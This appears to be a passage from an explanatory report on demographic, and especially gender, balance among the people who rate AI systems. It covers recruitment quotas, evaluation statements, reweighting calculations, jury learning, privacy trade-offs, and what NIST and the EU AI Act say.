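Developers can also rely less on raters by writing down how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings in training. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and risks imposing a narrow set of values.

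Giving a model written principles, like giving annotators detailed guidelines, moves the important judgement from the raters to whoever writes them. Suppose a principle tells a model to avoid jokes that demean people because of their gender. Somebody must decide whether a joke about husbands who can't cook is demeaning, or leave the model to decide.

Written principles do have the advantage over ratings that people can read them. A woman who thinks a published principle is too lenient can point to the sentence and argue for a different one, which she cannot do with a reward model trained on thousands of anonymous ratings.

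An AI judge needs written instructions too, even if only a sentence long. Ali and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that toxic language includes rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks, especially on cultural, racial or gender groups. They used that definition for every toxicity score in their experiment, whether the model had learned from women's ratings or men's.

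## What can be done about unbalanced panels, and at what cost?

Researchers can set quotas before rating begins, describe the panel when they publish, reweight the ratings afterwards, or train a model that lets a developer choose whose ratings count. Quotas are the most dependable option, and a quota for gender alone costs very little. Remedies applied after the ratings are collected can only work with the women and men who took part.

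### Recruiting a balanced panel

A quota sets how many people from each group can join a panel. A team that wants 100 evaluators for a chatbot could open 50 places to women and 50 to men, and close each group once it is full. In stratified recruitment, a more general version, the team divides the target population into groups (strata) and recruits a set number from each. Loakman and colleagues recommend this method to get more varied panels. The numbers need not match population shares. A team can recruit extra people from a small group to get a usable estimate of that group's ratings, then give the group less weight in the overall average.

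A quota sets how many women are on a panel, but not which women. The first 50 women to accept a paid online task have free time, an account on the platform and some interest in the subject, and they may rate differently from women who never saw the advertisement.

Prolific sells a "representative sample", which Pei and Jurgens used for POPQUORN. The sample is matched only on sex, age and race, not on education, politics or attitudes to AI, and everyone in it chose to join Prolific. It is therefore less representative than the name suggests, but matching on three traits is still much better than recruiting people who happen to be nearby.

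Even on a balanced panel, random assignment can leave some items with raters of mostly one gender. Drawing each item's raters separately from the women and the men prevents this at almost no cost.

Balancing a panel by gender alone is cheap. Petrova and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or about £2.25 each. At that rate, 100 evaluators cost about £225 before platform fees, whether 50 or 80 of them are men.

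Costs rise when researchers want balance within every combination of traits. Petrova and colleagues used 22 strata covering age, ethnicity and politics in two countries, and one person could count towards several. Adding strata for women and men in each country would make 26. A separate quota for every combination of the existing traits would mean 96 groups, and adding gender would double that to 192. With 50 people in each group, the study would need 9,600 participants, and some combinations might not have 50 members on the platform.

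### Describing the panel

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, short standard descriptions of a language dataset, including whose language it contains and who annotated it. Loakman and colleagues suggest a similar "evaluation statement" for studies in which people judge AI output. The table shows an example for an invented study of jokes written by two chatbots.

| Item | Invented example |
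|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | 40 |
| Who rated what | 200 jokes; each person rated 50, and each joke had five female and five male raters |
| Recruitment | Prolific, UK residents, with quotas for gender |
| Pay | £9 an hour |
| Age | 18–29: 12 people; 30–49: 18; 50 and over: 10 |
| Language | All fluent in English; first language of 36 |
| Gender | 20 women and 20 men, self-reported |
| Cultural background | All live in the UK; religion, politics and education not asked |
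| Expertise | No professional comedy writers |
| Definition | "Funny" means the joke made the evaluator smile or laugh |
| Changes after a pilot | Removed six jokes about a television show that few people knew |
| Training | Three practice jokes, with no "correct" ratings shown |
| Agreement | 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |

From this, a reader can tell that the panel can't show how non-binary people would rate the jokes, because the quotas left no places for them. The low agreement is also a reason not to trust any one joke's score. Another team could use the same information to repeat the study with a similar panel or deliberately choose a different one.

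Loakman and colleagues accept that gender or religion may be irrelevant to some tasks, but they still want researchers to report which traits they considered, because a trait can turn out to matter later. They also say that deliberately leaving out details such as agreement between evaluators could count as "intentionally deceptive". That description seems too harsh for papers that leave out gender, since many teams never asked evaluators for it.

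A statement like this takes half a page, and the team already knows most of what goes in it. The effort of writing one is a poor explanation for the gaps in the 17 papers that Loakman and colleagues surveyed. None of the papers reported gender, and only nine reported a test of agreement, five gave the pay and four described training.

### Reweighting the ratings

Suppose 80 men and 20 women each rate a chatbot once, and the target population is half women. The researcher can give each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel:

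- each man's weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625
- each woman's weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5

The men's and women's weights now each add up to 50. If men gave the chatbot an average of 3.0 and women 2.8, the plain average is 2.96 and the weighted average is 2.90, the same as a balanced panel with those group averages would give.

The cost is precision, because half of the result now depends on 20 people. A standard formula for the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as precise, divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

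100² ÷ (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 ÷ 156.25 = 64

The team paid for 100 ratings but gets the precision of 64, so the margin of error grows by a quarter. With 95 men and five women, the effective sample would be only 19. Reweighting can't correct a panel with no women.

For small panels, this loss can outweigh the benefit of reweighting. In the speech data, an 80% male panel shifts the average by 0.031, and the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2. With 100 independent ratings, reweighting would raise the typical error (combining chance with the shift) from about 0.124 to 0.150.

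When a panel is 80% men and the population is equally split, reweighting starts to improve accuracy at about 6.25 ÷ d² independent ratings, where d is the gap between men's and women's ratings in standard deviations. The threshold is roughly 870 ratings for speech quality, where the gap is 0.085, and 190 for harm to oneself from images, where it is 0.18. If a team can still recruit, adding women is better because it both removes the shift in the average rating and improves precision.

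Reweighting also works badly for a majority vote on a single item. If two men and one woman label a comment, weighting men and women equally gives each man 0.75 votes and the woman 1.5, so the vote is tied whenever she disagrees with both men.

Petrova and colleagues used a more elaborate method, a statistical model that estimates each chatbot's general appeal and then an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. The model pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero, so a few unusual people in a small group can't change the result much. The researchers then average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population in the census. This corrects only for the traits in the model, and gender was not one of them.

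### Choosing a simulated jury

Developers can also train a model on every individual rating instead of one label per item. This requires no demographic information, and in the experiment by Ali and colleagues it reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. But Xu and Jurgens point out that it needs more annotation and computing power, and makes it harder to decide which ratings to throw out as careless.

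Even when individual ratings are kept, someone must decide whose view a system should follow when it has to give one answer. The gender-aware speech predictor gave separate scores for women and men, with little benefit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the developer choose the make-up of a simulated panel.

The program was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 annotators also reported their gender, race, politics and other traits. The program predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a streaming service predicts what a subscriber will think of a film. It bases the prediction on the comment's text, the annotator's demographic groups and that person's other ratings.

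The developer then divides 12 jury seats between groups, for example six for women and six for men. The program picks 12 matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and uses the median of their averages as the verdict. A score of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic. The developer can reserve more seats for women when a post is about women, and can ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict.

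The program's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard program that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from identifying the individual.

The standard program was slightly less accurate for men (an error of 0.94) than for women (0.86), the opposite of what one would expect if it had learned men's standards. The difference by race was larger, with an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for White ones.

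Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each choose a 12-person jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, these had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The shares of women and men were both lower than in the dataset.

The moderators' juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions from "toxic" to "not toxic" or the reverse, which *The Consensus Trap* rounds to 14%. The changes fell mainly on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose label changed and 37% of the time about the rest.

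The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of the jury's make-up, because the researchers compared the juries with the standard program, which differed in both panel and prediction method. A jury with the same make-up as the dataset would also have reversed some decisions. Comparing the moderators' juries with that one would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices.

Jury learning also gives the developer a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist system, and that a platform might blame its jury for unpopular decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting the public try out other juries. The people being simulated also have no chance to object to predictions of their views, so a developer would need to check the predictions with people from the groups concerned.

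### Objections to demographic balancing

Demographic questions can intrude on people's privacy. Pei and Jurgens reduced the problem by asking after the task, explaining why they wanted the information and letting people decline. More than 95% of participants in the offensiveness study completed the questionnaire. But they were strangers to the researchers, on a platform that already held some of the same details. A junior researcher whose supervisor asks about gender or religion may feel less free to refuse.

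Loakman and colleagues advise collecting only the detail needed to describe the panel, such as nationality instead of home town and a ten-year age band instead of an exact age. For many studies, gender, a broad age band and language would be enough.

Small panels create a harder problem, because describing them can reveal who gave which ratings. If a laboratory reports that its four evaluators included one woman, and that women gave its chatbot a 2, all her colleagues know her score. Larger panels can have the same problem. Three gender options, six age bands and five ethnic groups make 90 combinations, so many members of a 30-person panel would be the only person with their combination.

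The usual way to protect annotators' privacy is to publish separate totals for each trait and keep individual records private. This conflicts with releasing every rating for others to reanalyse. Gordon and colleagues call the balance between privacy and accountability an open question, and want developers to warn annotators that someone might recover their details from the data. For a panel of four, it may be best to publish the number of women but not their average rating.

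Another objection is that balancing by gender treats women as interchangeable. Xu and Jurgens warn that models built around demographic groups can reinforce the boundaries between groups and hide disagreement within them. This is a serious problem for a model presented as giving "the female view", and for a panel whose only woman is expected to speak for all women.

This objection is weaker against quotas, because a quota of 50 women requires no assumption about what any of them thinks. If women disagree with each other, that is a reason to recruit many of them. The objection is stronger against reweighting, because in the 80–20 example each woman's rating counts as much as four men's, however unusual her taste.

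Equal quotas for women and men can also exclude non-binary people, who are usually too few to analyse separately. In POPQUORN, non-binary raters gave comments offensiveness scores 0.235 points lower than men. The published p-value is below 0.001, but the analysis had no term for individual raters, so a few lenient raters could have produced the gap.

A study can include non-binary people in its overall result without publishing a separate average for them. If several studies ask about gender the same way, researchers can later combine the answers.

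Gender may also be the wrong trait to balance, since age or ethnicity made a larger difference to ratings in several studies. This is a good argument against balancing only gender, but it doesn't do much to justify ignoring gender, since adding it to a list of single-trait quotas costs almost nothing.

For some tasks, experience may be more relevant than any demographic category. Seven of the 16 moderators in the jury study said they gave groups more or less say based on each group's relevant experience or knowledge. A team testing a harassment filter could ask people whether anyone has harassed them online, and recruit both those who say yes and those who say no. This would be more informative than using gender as a proxy for that experience, but the question is more intrusive.

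For some tasks, expertise should come before balance. A program that interprets brain scans has to be checked by people who can read them, so the developer should first find qualified radiologists, then look for balance among those available, and accept some imbalance if the alternative is a less competent panel. Patients can serve on a separate panel that judges whether the program's explanation is clear or upsetting.

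Balancing panels with staff from a mostly male laboratory also gives its women more work. Suppose a laboratory has 30 men and ten women, and its projects need 80 evaluation sessions a year. If women do half of the sessions, each woman does four and each man does about 1.3. Each woman then loses three times as much research time as each man, in a field that already has few women.

Recruiting outside the laboratory solves most of this. If the work has to stay in-house because the system is secret, managers can pay for the time or count it towards promotion. They can also settle for fewer women on routine checks and save balanced panels for subjective judgements, such as whether a joke is insulting.

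### What do official texts ask for?

The main US guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Under its Measure 2.2, evaluations involving human subjects should protect those subjects and represent the relevant population. The provision sets no quota and does not single out gender. An all-male panel would fall short for a chatbot aimed at the general public but might be appropriate for a tool used only by prostate cancer patients.

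NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary and under revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", misinformation and climate change. NIST still listed the new version as in progress on the framework's web page in August 2026.

The instruction need not affect Measure 2.2, which concerns whether a test is valid and does not mention diversity. Govern 3.1 is a more obvious target because it calls for a team with diverse demographics, disciplines and experience to inform decisions about AI risk. If NIST cuts that provision and keeps Measure 2.2, the framework will still support representative panels of evaluators but will give less guidance on who designs the evaluation.

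The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the opposite emphasis. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct whose aims include inclusive design, through measures such as diverse development teams and the participation of people with a stake in the system. It covers who builds a system and whom the builders consult, but does not mention evaluation panels. A company could follow such a code with a mixed team of engineers and still have only men judge whether its chatbot's jokes are offensive.
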